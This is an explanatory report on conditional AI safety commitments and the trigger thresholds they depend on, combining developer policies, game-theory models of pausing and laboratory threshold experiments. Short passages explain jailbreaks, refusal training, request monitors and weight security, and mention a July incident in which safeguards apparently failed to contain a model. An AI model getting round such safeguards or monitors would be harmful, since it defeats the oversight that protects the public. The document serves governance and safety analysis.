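# Conditional AI safety commitments with uncertain triggers: how developers adopt them, keep them and share their cost

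## What a conditional commitment is and how its trigger can be unclear

A conditional commitment, also called an if-then commitment, is a promise to take a stated action if a stated condition is met. In AI safety, the action is usually to add safeguards, delay a release or pause development. The condition, or trigger, is usually a dangerous ability in an AI model or something rival companies do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023. GovAI, a research institute, reports in its analysis of that policy, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. These commitments matter most at frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of ability so far. The triggers are often vague, hard to measure, or dependent on facts that only a competitor knows.

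### One commitment, taken apart

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, helped the AI evaluation nonprofit METR develop the idea in 2023. His 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank, works through one hypothetical example at length. The example overlaps heavily with what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by then.

In the commitment Karnofsky describes, the condition is that a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a chemical or biological one. Karnofsky calls this condition a tripwire. Companies mostly use the term "capability threshold" for a level of ability at which they say more safeguards or a pause are required. Karnofsky's malicious person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no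 deep expertise. A substantial chance might mean anything above 10 percent. He doesn't specify how much damage counts as catastrophic.

If a model reaches the tripwire, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from extracting such advice. It may store the model only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it. Karnofsky thinks this probably means pausing further development at the first warning signs.

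Karnofsky's example doesn't say who decides that the tripwire has been reached, and he looks to outside auditors and regulators to take on that role eventually. For now, developers mostly judge themselves. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily make the final call on a risk assessment. These people work for the company that a positive finding would burden. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes "an enormous amount of pressure" inside Anthropic to declare that its models fell short of the higher thresholds, since crossing one would have obliged the company to pause alone. He added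 that he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls, but this is an insider's judgment that outsiders have little means of checking.

The remaining part is the escape clause, which lets a party relax its commitment. It is itself a trigger, so someone has to judge whether its conditions have been met. Karnofsky suggests that an early voluntary promise might lapse if a developer outside it comes close to building more capable models. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* has a narrower clause, which lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment and check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

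### Testing for the trigger

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do or help a person do. For the weapons example, the ideal experiment would give one group of novices the model along with public resources, give a control group the resources alone, and see who succeeded in making and releasing a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can approximate it with laboratory tasks that pose similar difficulties and use a safe substitute for the dangerous agent. They can also put a human expert in the model's place, let novices consult the expert by chat, note where the help matters most, and turn the transcripts into quick automated questions. Most of the testing that Karnofsky described in 2024 was simpler still, and used biology and chemistry questions much easier than the task that people worry about.

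A model that fails an easy test is unlikely to manage the hard task, so a failure is fairly good evidence of safety. A pass is only weak evidence that the model can do the hard task, and it may reflect memorised answers. A failure can also mislead, because the testers may have prompted the model badly, or somebody may later train it further or connect it to better tools. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, where the developer acts when tests suggest that the model is getting near the tripwire, without waiting for proof that it has crossed.

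There are two broad kinds of safeguards. The first kind limits what users can get from the model. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run other AI systems that watch for such requests, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. Red teams test these defences by searching for jailbreaks, which are patterns of dialogue that get a model to drop its restrictions. The second kind secures the model's weights, because anyone who has them may be able to undo the refusal training.

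### Karnofsky's case for waiting on a condition

People disagree sharply about whether and when dangerous models will arrive. Karnofsky argues that an if-then commitment can win support from both camps. Those who expect the danger soon can also expect real safeguards soon. Sceptics give up little beyond the effort of running evaluations, because the commitment doesn't require safeguards or slow development unless the dangerous capability appears.

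He also saw the commitments as a trial run for law. Companies would try out evaluations and safeguards and learn which were practical. Formal standards and outside audits would follow, and governments could then base regulations on the procedures that had worked, perhaps as early as two years later. The commitments would also help companies plan, because a company that expected to hit the tripwire in a given year would know when its defences had to be ready.

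The prediction about law came partly true. Governments have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, through California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act (Anthropic, 2026). But Karnofsky himself wrote in February 2026 that regulation had not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated circumstances.

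The claim about needless slowdowns has a deeper problem, which is that it depends on people recognising a trigger when they reach it. Karnofsky had already granted in the primer that testers will probably never be able to fully rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of weapons assistance was low. Applying safeguards because a developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold is called precautionary activation. More than nine months later, after supporting a large laboratory trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky concluded that he had been wrong to imagine a single "risk line" that companies would reach early enough to prevent serious danger and late enough for the evidence to persuade governments.

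Anthropic reports that in that case it could put the protections in place alone and at reasonable cost. A long pause would cost far more, so a developer has much less reason to undertake one only because "we cannot rule it out".

### Four things that can be unclear

Trigger uncertainty covers several different doubts, and a commitment can suffer from all of them at once.

- Where real danger begins. When Karnofsky wrote his primer, researchers were still testing whether even a human expert, advising remotely, could get a novice through the making of a chemical or biological weapon.
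- What the written trigger means. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research to settle whether it would count as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, yet dramatically faster than it would be without advanced AI tools (the answer was no).
- Whether a given model meets the trigger. OpenAI first said that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability and then, after more tests, concluded in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* of 1 September 2026 that it did.
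- Whether rivals have met a participation condition, a trigger that depends on what other parties do. Anthropic promises to delay dangerous models in some situations that turn on its competitors' progress or safety measures, and concedes that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether the situation applies.

Different doubts about a trigger need different remedies. More testing helps to classify a particular model but doesn't clarify a badly worded threshold. A developer can reword the threshold, as Anthropic did, without learning where danger begins. Finding out what rivals are doing requires disclosure or inspection, which a developer can't replace by studying its own models. Economists study uncertainty about where danger begins through threshold games, in which players avoid a shared loss only if their combined contributions reach a certain level.

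Two of the doubts can also change at the same time. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. Two weeks later, the company announced its verdict on Astra under that framework.

### Two developers deciding whether to pause

A participation condition exists because a developer that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors. The two small games below illustrate this risk. In each, developers A and B choose between pausing and continuing. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher is better. The numbers come from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which uses them for cooperation in general, so they are only illustrative for a pause.

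In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by continuing whatever the other does:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **A continues** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If B pauses, A gets 1.5 by continuing and 1 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 0 by continuing and −0.5 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing in either case, and the same is true for B. Both continue and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had paused.

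In an assurance game, each player prefers to cooperate if the other does, and not otherwise:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **A continues** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

A developer now gains nothing extra by racing ahead of a paused rival. A joint pause and a joint race are each stable once both developers expect it. Here, a developer holds back from pausing because it fears pausing alone. On these numbers, A should pause only if it is at least 55 percent sure that B will.

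In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose that A can bind itself to pause if and only if B pauses. B can then no longer get 1.5 by continuing while A pauses. It gets 0 if it continues and 1 if it pauses, so it pauses, and the dilemma is solved. Dafoe and colleagues describe this solution, which assumes that A can see what B is doing.

A slightly weaker assumption is that A misses one violation in five and, in those cases, pauses while B continues. B's expected payoff from continuing is then a fifth of 1.5, or 0.3, which is still less than the 1 it would get by pausing. A's expected loss is 0.1. Now suppose each developer can either make this conditional promise or simply continue. If both promise and agree on a day to start, each gets 1. If only one promises, it expects to lose 0.1, and if both continue, each gets 0. Each therefore wants to promise if the other does and to continue if the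 other continues, which makes this an assurance game instead of a prisoner's dilemma.

The promise changes B's incentives only if A can tell reliably enough whether B has paused. If A misses more than two violations in three, B's expected gain from continuing exceeds 1 and B is again tempted to continue. False alarms also weaken the incentive to pause, because a developer that wrongly thinks its rival has cheated will resume work and leave the rival pausing alone. With these payoffs, B has reason to pause only while A's rates of missed violations and false alarms add up to less than two thirds. An unclear participation condition can therefore undo the change in incentives.

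The solution also requires a binding promise, and Dafoe and colleagues list contracts, sunk costs, physical constraints and reputation among the ways to make one. A voluntary company policy depends mostly on reputation, and Karnofsky points out that Anthropic always kept the power to revise its own policy.

He also doubts that the present race fits the prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. As stated, this objection is puzzling, since the temptation to exploit a rival's pause is part of the prisoner's dilemma. The objection holds if those companies would also prefer an open race to a joint pause. A conditional promise would then offer them nothing they want, and better monitoring would not change their minds.

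### Cheap talk and costly signals

It would help a developer to know which kind of rival it faces, and it could simply ask. The rival's answer would be cheap talk, which is communication that doesn't bind the speaker or directly affect its payoff. Cheap talk can work well in an assurance game. If A announces that it will pause and B believes it, B's best reply is to pause, which gives A good reason to keep its word. In a prisoner's dilemma, A would want B to believe the announcement but would continue anyway, so B has no reason to believe it.

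Where interests conflict in this way, a costly signal may still carry information. A costly signal is an act that shows willingness to cooperate because an unwilling party would not accept the burden of doing it. Dafoe and colleagues give the standard example of a student's grades, which can be a credible sign of aptitude.

Adopting an if-then commitment is a poor signal by this standard. The commitment requires little until the trigger is near, which makes it attractive to sceptics but also easy to adopt for a company that has no intention of keeping it. Spending money or giving up time is more informative. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent, and OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has paused internal training at times, held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, and accepted slower releases. Those are real sacrifices,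 but OpenAI made them after its safeguards had failed in the July incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, and a developer with no interest in cooperating might also have stopped to repair its own containment.

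## Experiments on avoiding a catastrophe whose threshold is unknown

The closest laboratory evidence on unclear triggers comes from climate economics. Countries have to cut emissions before the climate crosses a tipping point whose exact location is unknown. Economists imitate this problem in the laboratory with threshold games, where they can keep the danger the same and make only the threshold's location less certain, which nobody can do with real AI developers.

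### An uncertain loss and an uncertain threshold

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and put them in groups of ten. They did not tell the students that the game had anything to do with climate. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, of which ten cost €0.10 each and ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Each student also had €20 that they could not spend, so nobody could go home in debt.

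Each student first proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. These announcements bound nobody. The students then saw what the others had announced and decided how many chips to buy. Afterwards, a computerised spinning wheel fixed any value that was still uncertain. Ten groups played each of four versions:

| Version | Loss per player | Chips needed | Average chips bought per group | Groups that escaped the loss |
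|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything known | €15 | 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Loss uncertain | €10 to €20 | 150 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold uncertain | €15 | 100 to 200 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | €10 to €20 | 100 to 200 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

When the students knew the threshold, most groups bought almost exactly the number of chips they needed, and the most common choice was an equal share of 15 chips. Two groups failed, each because one person bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. Uncertainty about the threshold cut contributions roughly in half, while uncertainty about the loss had no significant effect. Of the 20 groups that faced an uncertain threshold, 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the catastrophe. The other four had chances of between 7 and 20 percent, and all four lost when the wheel was spun.

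The payoffs explain most of this. If the group is on course to reach a known threshold of 150, a player can save €5 by holding back five expensive chips, but the group then misses the threshold and the player loses €15. If the size of the loss is uncertain, the player still loses at least €10, so holding back costs more than it saves.

If the threshold can lie anywhere between 100 and 200, the group does best when all ten players buy all their chips, which is also the only way to be sure of safety. But if the other nine do so, a player who holds back ten expensive chips saves €10. That player gives up €0.50 in small payments and raises the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, an expected loss of €1.50. The player comes out €8 ahead, while each of the others is €2 worse off.

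If everyone reasons this way, they all end up much worse off. Each student would have left with €30 if all had bought every chip, and with €16 if nobody had bought any. Roughly three in ten students bought nothing, and slightly more bought exactly ten chips, as one would expect if they bought only the cheap ones. On average, the students had pledged about twice what they gave. Most were risk averse, but Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that this affected their choices.

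### The dividing line

Barrett and Dannenberg's explanation is that an uncertain threshold turns one kind of game into another. A simplified version of their model, with a single price and without the €0.05 payments, shows how.

N players contribute toward a threshold that is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width W. Each player loses X if the group falls short, and each unit contributed costs its giver c. If the group's total is inside the range, one more unit raises the chance of reaching the threshold by 1/W, so it is worth X/W to the player who gives it and NX/W to the whole group.

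A self-interested player gives the unit if X/W is at least c, which means that W is at most X/c. The group gains from the unit as long as W is at most NX/c. When W is between X/c and NX/c, the players face a prisoner's dilemma, because each wants the others to give but would rather give nothing.

Suppose five AI developers can avoid a catastrophe by delaying their models, and each developer's weeks of delay count toward a shared total. Each would lose 20 units in the catastrophe and 1 unit for each week it delays. The dividing line is then 20 weeks.

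If everyone knows that a total delay of 30 weeks is enough, each developer can delay for six. If the others do so, a developer that skips its six weeks saves 6 but loses 20, so it has no reason to cheat. A worse outcome, in which nobody delays, is also stable, because a lone developer would have to supply all 30 weeks to avoid a loss of 20. A known threshold therefore produces an assurance game.

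If the threshold can lie anywhere between 10 and 50 weeks, W is 40, and a week of delay is worth 20/40, or 0.5, to the developer that delays and 2.5 to all five together. The group would do best if each developer delayed ten weeks, giving up 10 to make them all safe. But a developer that cuts a week gains 1 and loses only 0.5 in expectation. The same is true of the next week and the one after. If all five follow this reasoning, nobody delays and each loses 20.

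Finally, suppose that research narrows the threshold's possible range to 15 weeks, between 22.5 and 37.5 weeks. A week of delay is now worth 1.33 to the developer that gives it, which is more than the developer loses by delaying. Each developer can delay 7.5 weeks without any of them being tempted to delay less. The midpoint is still 30 weeks, so the narrower range alone makes cooperation possible again.

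The widest range of possible thresholds at which cooperation can survive depends on the size of the loss relative to the cost of a week's delay. If the loss were ten times as large, the range could be ten times as wide. The number of developers doesn't affect this limit, and neither does the midpoint of the range, unless the delay becomes so long that each developer would rather accept the catastrophe.

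Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the prediction with the same chips, prices and loss. They compared five versions, with 100 students in each. The versions differed only in the width of the range, and the midpoint was always 150. In the full model, the line is X/(c − b), where c is the price of an expensive chip and b is the €0.05 payment, which gives 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

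| Chips needed | Return to the buyer on a €1 chip inside the range | Groups certain to escape the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the target | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

The six remaining groups in the 145-to-155 version each had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. When the range was 140 to 160, only ten chips wider, every group suffered the catastrophe. Behaviour changed about where the theory predicted. However, even when the range is narrow enough for cooperation to be stable, failing to cooperate is also stable, so the players still have to coordinate on cooperating.

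There are reasons for some caution about how sharp this result is. Each version had only ten groups, and the students had already played five practice rounds with changing partners, in which they may have learned not to trust pledges. Every result that the 2012 and 2014 papers both report for the 150 and 100-to-200 versions is identical, so the later paper probably reuses the earlier data and isn't a replication. Other laboratories have not always seen the same collapse. When players keep their pledges, groups can continue contributing despite an uncertain threshold.

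### Early warning signals

If cooperation depends on the width of the range of possible thresholds, better science might restore it. A warning that a tipping point is near could reduce uncertainty below the level at which cooperation fails. However, the students in the 2014 experiment knew from the start how precise their information was. A real warning would reach people who had already been acting under much greater uncertainty, and perhaps failing to cooperate.

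Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, built that delay into their game. They recruited 240 people at the University of Western Australia and put them in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and, in each of ten rounds, could pay $0, $2 or $4 towards avoiding the loss. If the group fell short, every player lost 90 percent of their remaining money.

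Ten groups knew the threshold was $120. The researchers told the other 30 groups only that it was equally likely to be any whole dollar amount from $0 to $240. After five rounds, without advance warning, they told ten of these 30 groups that the range had narrowed to between $84 and $156, and another ten that it had narrowed to between $108 and $132.

| What the groups knew about the threshold | Average total contribution | Average chance of escaping the loss |
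|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119.0 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101.4 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 halfway | $109.4 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 halfway | $124.2 | 61% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but the vaguer one did not. The effect on safety is less certain. With so few groups, the rise from 42 to 61 percent could be due to chance, and Hurlstone and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was somewhat too small to detect an effect of this size.

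The groups' response to the precise warning was also discouraging. They could have eliminated the risk by reaching $132, or $22 per player, but most aimed for the midpoint of $120, or $20 per player, which leaves an even chance of disaster. Only two groups in ten reached $132. A developer would make the same mistake if it set its limit at the best estimate of where a capability becomes dangerous, with no buffer below it.

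Uncertainty reduced contributions by about 15 percent here, compared with half in Magdeburg. Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that groups of players who cared only about their own money would contribute about $11 in total, but these groups gave nine times as much. Repeated rounds probably helped, since players could see whether the others were paying. But the 42 percent chance of escape is also partly due to the design. The range of possible thresholds started at $0, so every dollar improved a group's chances, while the Magdeburg groups needed at least 100 chips to have any chance.

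*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, a follow-up by Hurlstone, White and Newell, examines how groups respond to warnings that the danger is closer than they thought. The experiment recruited 750 people online and put them in groups of five, with 25 groups in each of six versions. Each player had 40 tokens and could contribute up to four in each of ten rounds. Some groups were first told that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was really between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155. They therefore had to contribute more to avoid the catastrophe.

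These groups' contributions rose sharply after the warning. Every group that received the more precise warning passed 100 tokens, the midpoint of the original range, compared with 80 percent of groups that had the original range and no warning. Only 36 percent of groups with the more precise warning reached the new midpoint of 150. With the vaguer warning, 28 percent did, the same share as among groups that had faced an uncertain threshold of 100 to 200 from the start.

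Time was part of the problem, because five players could pay at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds. A group that had paid 60 by the time of the warning needed to pay another 90 to reach 150. Knowing the threshold is also much less help when the threshold is high. Among groups that knew the exact threshold from the first round, all succeeded when it was 100 tokens, but only 64 percent did when it was 150, which required three quarters of each player's money.

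Hurlstone and colleagues (2025) suggest that for a signal to be precise enough, uncertainty may have to shrink to somewhere between 30 and 10 percent of the threshold value, but this is not a reliable rule of thumb for other dangers. Their successful warning, a range of $108 to $132, was accurate to within 10 percent on either side of the midpoint. In Magdeburg, a range with the same relative precision, 135 to 165 chips, led only to failures, and the range that worked was accurate to about 3 percent. In the simplified model, the tolerable width depends on the size of the loss and the cost of avoiding it. Both differ from one danger to another, so no single percentage can be right for all of them.

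AI developers couldn't apply a percentage rule anyway, because they have no agreed scale for measuring the distance to a catastrophe. Capability evaluations can give early warning, but the best way to learn where a threshold lies is to get closer to it, and by then it may be too late to stop. Hurlstone and colleagues make this point about the climate, and Karnofsky is disappointed with the idea of a clear "risk line" for AI for much the same reason.

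### When one developer can undo everyone else's restraint

In all these games, contributions are added together, so one player can make up for another who gives too little. AI development may not work like that. If the danger comes from the most capable model in existence, four developers that pause do little good while a fifth carries on, because their pause doesn't make the fifth developer's model any safer.

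In the five-developer example, suppose instead that safety depends on whichever developer delays least, and that the shortest delay needed lies anywhere between 2 and 10 weeks (the earlier range of 10 to 50 weeks divided by five). Each developer still loses 20 in a catastrophe and 1 for each week it delays. If all five plan to delay ten weeks, a developer that cuts one week raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to one eighth. It saves 1 but loses an expected 2.5, so it sticks to the plan.

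The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, although the uncertainty is the same. No developer can free ride, because the others cannot make up for a week it skips. But if one developer refuses to delay at all, the other four gain nothing by waiting, and each does better to carry on. Zero delay is stable, and so is any common delay between about three and a half weeks and ten. Whether the developers end up safe depends on whether each trusts the least cautious of the others to wait.

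Laboratory groups do badly at these games when the threshold is uncertain, because a few low contributors can make a group fail even when everyone else has paid. Even in the Magdeburg experiment, where contributions were added together and everyone knew the threshold, a single person caused each of the two failures.

The example also leaves out the main reason for racing. A student who held back chips saved money but didn't take any business from the other students, whereas a developer that carries on while its rivals wait may win their customers. If each week of extra progress brought in more than 1.5 in new business, cutting a week of waiting would be profitable, and developers would again face a prisoner's dilemma.

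The laboratory finding that uncertainty about the size of the loss does not harm cooperation may not apply to AI developers. In the Magdeburg experiment the loss was uncertain but never below €10, and its average stayed at €15. AI developers disagree about whether there is a catastrophe to avoid at all. If one of the five thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the danger is real, its expected loss falls from 20 to 2, and in the original game its dividing line falls from a range of 20 weeks to 2. For a developer that expects to lose 200, the line is at 200 weeks. When developers have little idea where the threshold is, only those who think AI might end their company, or everyone's, have a selfish reason to hold back.

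*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) shows the same dependence in a model of two rival countries that choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. If its rival pauses, each country prefers to pause too only when a loss of control would be harmful enough. Each country has its own cut-off for this harm, which shifts with the capability gap between the leader and the laggard. A change in a country's belief about the size of the loss can therefore move it from one game to another. One region of the model, called the Trust Game, is an assurance game.

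### Models of AI races

Economists who model AI races have mostly varied what competitors know about each other, but rarely what they know about the danger. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an influential 2016 example by Armstrong and co-authors. Each team chooses how much care to take, and taking less care improves its chance of winning. In different versions of the model, teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. In every version, they know how likely a careless winner is to cause a disaster.

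A more recent model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), best captures the leader's power over everyone else's safety. In it, two firms can change their speed of development at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than a firm at full speed. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is level with safety research or behind it. Once that firm gets ahead, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time, and the risk never falls as the gap widens. The laggard's position does not affect the risk.

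Pacing here means moving at the speed of safety research. Suppose both firms' profits grow at rate p when both race, and safety research moves at a fraction g of full speed, so profits grow at rate gp when both pace. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is a constant λ per year whenever the leader is ahead of safety research. If firms discount future profits at rate r, racing forever is worth 1/(r − p + λ) to each firm, as a multiple of its current profits, and pacing forever is worth 1/(r − gp). Pacing is therefore better for both if λ exceeds (1 − g)p, the growth they give up by slowing down. For example, if profits would grow by 20 percent a year under racing and safety research moves at half speed, pacing means giving up ten percentage points of growth, so it is better for both firms if racing carries a yearly risk of disaster of more than about 10 percent.

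The firms may not end up with the outcome that is better for both. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, and when it is high, pacing is. At intermediate levels both are stable, and which one the firms reach depends on what they expect of each other. If its rival races regardless, a firm that slows down leaves the frontier where it was and removes no risk. If both are pacing, a firm that pulls ahead prompts its rival to race too, so it gains very little lead. When the risk is high enough, a firm can stop racing and rely on its rival's own fear of disaster to make the rival slow down as well.

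The pacing strategy amounts to a conditional commitment with a participation condition. Each firm holds back while the other does and races if it falls behind. The threat to race works because each firm sees the other's progress at once. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide a new capability until they deploy it. A firm can then build a real lead before its rival reacts, and the longer the delay, the harder pacing is to sustain. Faster safety research favours pacing but doesn't remove the racing equilibrium, even when it moves almost at full speed.

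Both firms in this model know exactly how far safety research has come. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg, 2026) comes closer to the problem of an unknown threshold. In Fudenberg's model, each step forward carries some risk of disaster, and stopping removes all further risk, even though the firms keep earning from what they have already built. This is equivalent to a threshold hidden somewhere ahead. When the firms survive a step, they learn that the threshold wasn't there, but they learn nothing about the next step.

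Competing firms push the frontier at least as far as a monopolist would. How much further depends on what they know about each other. With perfect information, they go no further than a firm would if it kept wrongly believing that its rival was about to stop. Such a firm overestimates the profit from each new step, so it continues for longer than it should. If the information arrives late, the firms push the frontier further. When trust is low, they race until disaster strikes, which happens with probability one.

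These results suggest that rivals' secrecy may be at least as damaging as ignorance of the danger, but they don't compare the two, because neither model varies what the firms know about the threshold while holding fixed what they know about each other. Barrett and Dannenberg did vary knowledge of the threshold, but in a game where contributions add up and there is no race to win. Neither literature covers the case that matters most for AI, a race towards a threshold that firms know with varying precision.

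Researchers also disagree about whether fear of a shared disaster restrains a race at all. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that it does not, however large the disaster. It argues that a firm would suffer the same loss whether it or its rival moved first, so only the prize affects its decision.

This holds if the catastrophe will come regardless of what the firm does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's restraint can prevent the disaster because its rival may hold back in response or stop independently. The models differ mainly in how the rival responds. A developer that is sure its rivals will continue has no selfish reason to pause, and making the danger look worse won't change that.

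### Penalties in place of a known threshold

Writing a precise threshold into a company's policy does not by itself reproduce the effect of a known threshold in the experiments. The known threshold worked because groups that missed it suffered a large loss. A developer that passes the number in its own policy suffers no similar loss unless somebody imposes one.

Barrett and Dannenberg similarly conclude that countries should stop relying on fear of the climate tipping point and create the incentive to cooperate themselves. Their main example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. If a country would lose more from those restrictions than it would gain by free riding, it wants to join as long as it expects the others to join, even if it doesn't know where the environmental danger begins.

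In the five-developer game with a threshold between 10 and 50 weeks, a developer gains 0.5 for each week it cuts from its delay. A penalty of more than 0.5 for each week cut would outweigh that gain. The developers would still have to agree on how long to delay, and someone would have to detect who had gone back to work early.

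## Experiments on pledges and unequal burdens

Developers that want to delay together have to agree on how much delay is enough and who will supply it. The threshold experiments include a small version of this negotiation, because players announce their intentions before they pay. Researchers can compare these announcements with what the players did.

### Proposals, pledges and contributions

In Barrett and Dannenberg's Magdeburg experiment, each student proposed how many chips the group should buy in total and pledged how many they personally intended to buy. In AI, a joint statement that the industry should slow down resembles a proposal, a company's own safety policy resembles a pledge, and a release that the company holds back is a contribution.

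A player's proposal, pledge and contribution can differ because only the contribution costs money. If the threshold is known, a player has little reason to exaggerate, because the others plan around the pledge. If the pledge is false, the group misses the threshold and the player loses €15 too. If the threshold is uncertain, each player wants to buy few chips while the others buy many, so players use proposals and pledges to persuade the others to give more.

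The table shows the average for each version of the game, with the pledges of all ten group members added together:

| Version | Proposed total | Pledged total | Chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything known | 151.9 | 147 | 150.9 |
| Loss uncertain | 149.1 | 144 | 155.5 |
| Threshold uncertain | 166.3 | 158 | 77.2 |
| Both uncertain | 167.0 | 155 | 79.9 |

When the students knew the threshold, 98 percent of them bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82 percent bought fewer than they had pledged.

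When the threshold was uncertain, the groups already fell short at the proposal stage. Only 29 percent of students proposed 200 chips, the one total that was sure to be enough. Questionnaire answers suggest that students proposed less because they used proposals to motivate the others and thought a figure below 200 would be more credible.

Barrett expects real negotiations to go the same way. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Climate negotiations and approaching catastrophes* (2012), which summarises a talk he gave, describes states that know the best target but propose a weaker one, pledge too little to meet it, and then do less than they pledged. The experiment supports the last step much better than the second. With an uncertain threshold, pledges were only about 8 chips below proposals (5 when everything was known), but purchases were 81 chips below pledges.

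The students in every version came from the same university, so it is unlikely that some groups were more honest than others. They more likely broke their pledges because an uncertain threshold removed the incentive to keep them. If so, a developer's good record on commitments with clear triggers is weak evidence of how it will behave when a trigger is unclear.

Broken pledges might matter less if players could respond to them. In the Australian experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, players announced proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds, and the average proposal became the group's agreed target. After every round they could see who was keeping their pledge. The gaps between proposals, pledges and contributions still grew with uncertainty. All three were close together in groups that knew the threshold and in groups that received the precise warning, and the latter contributed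 slightly more than they had pledged. In groups with a wider range of possible thresholds, pledges were below proposals and contributions were below pledges.

### Known and unknown odds

The players in both experiments knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely, but AI developers have no agreed probabilities for the level of capability at which danger begins. Economists call uncertainty "risk" when the odds are known and "ambiguity" when they are not.

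*On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) compared the two kinds of threshold in an experiment with 180 students in Magdeburg. Hurlstone and colleagues later borrowed its basic design, including the groups of six, ten rounds and 90 percent loss.

Ten groups knew that the threshold was €120. For ten others, it could be any of 13 values from €0 to €240, all equally likely. The last ten groups faced the same 13 values, but neither they nor the researchers knew the odds in advance. To create these odds, the researchers sent one student to another room to distribute 52 balls among the 13 values in any way the student liked, without explaining why. A ball drawn at the end of the session set the threshold.

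Players in this experiment proposed a total for the group but did not pledge individual amounts.

| What players knew | Average first proposal | Average contribution per group | Lowest and highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of €120 | €121.8 | €121.2 | €120 and €126 |
| Equal odds, €0 to €240 | €124.1 | €101.4 | €58 and €122 |
| Unknown odds, €0 to €240 | €122.9 | €83.0 | €26 and €118 |

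The first proposals were almost identical, so nobody could have predicted from them which groups would pay least. Uncertainty clearly affects contributions, but the further effect of not knowing the odds is less certain, because it is not statistically significant once the analysis accounts for the groups' first proposals and first-round payments. An earlier version of the study, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011), included a second set of groups with partly unknown odds, whose contributions were also low and erratic.

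A group that pays less than it proposed may not have made a mistake. With equal odds, a group's expected earnings were highest when it contributed €100 in total, which gave it a 46 percent chance of escaping the loss. Paying more would have improved its chances but left its members with less money to protect. On average, these groups contributed about the right amount, but their proposals were too high. With unknown odds, nobody can calculate the right amount, so players cannot tell whether a low contribution is sensible or selfish.

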